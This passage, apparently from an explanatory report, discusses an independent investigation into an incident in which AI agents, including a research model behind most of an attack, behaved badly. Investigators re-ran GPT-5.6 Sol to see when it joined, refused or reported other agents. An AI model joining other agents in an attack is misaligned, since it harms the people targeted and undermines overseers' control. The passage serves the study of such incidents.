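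Even here, the investigators depended on the owner's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates and questions they could cover and could remove non-public information from the report. They say that no removal important to their conclusions went undisclosed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader called the terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should require companies to submit to such inquiries after serious incidents.

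As well as reading the records, investigators with a copy of the model could put it in the same situation many times, changing one detail to see when it joined, refused or reported the others. Nobody could do this with Malinovsky, whose motives remain uncertain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that would require such tests, including whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training had caused its behaviour. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

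The investigators at OpenAI could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either.
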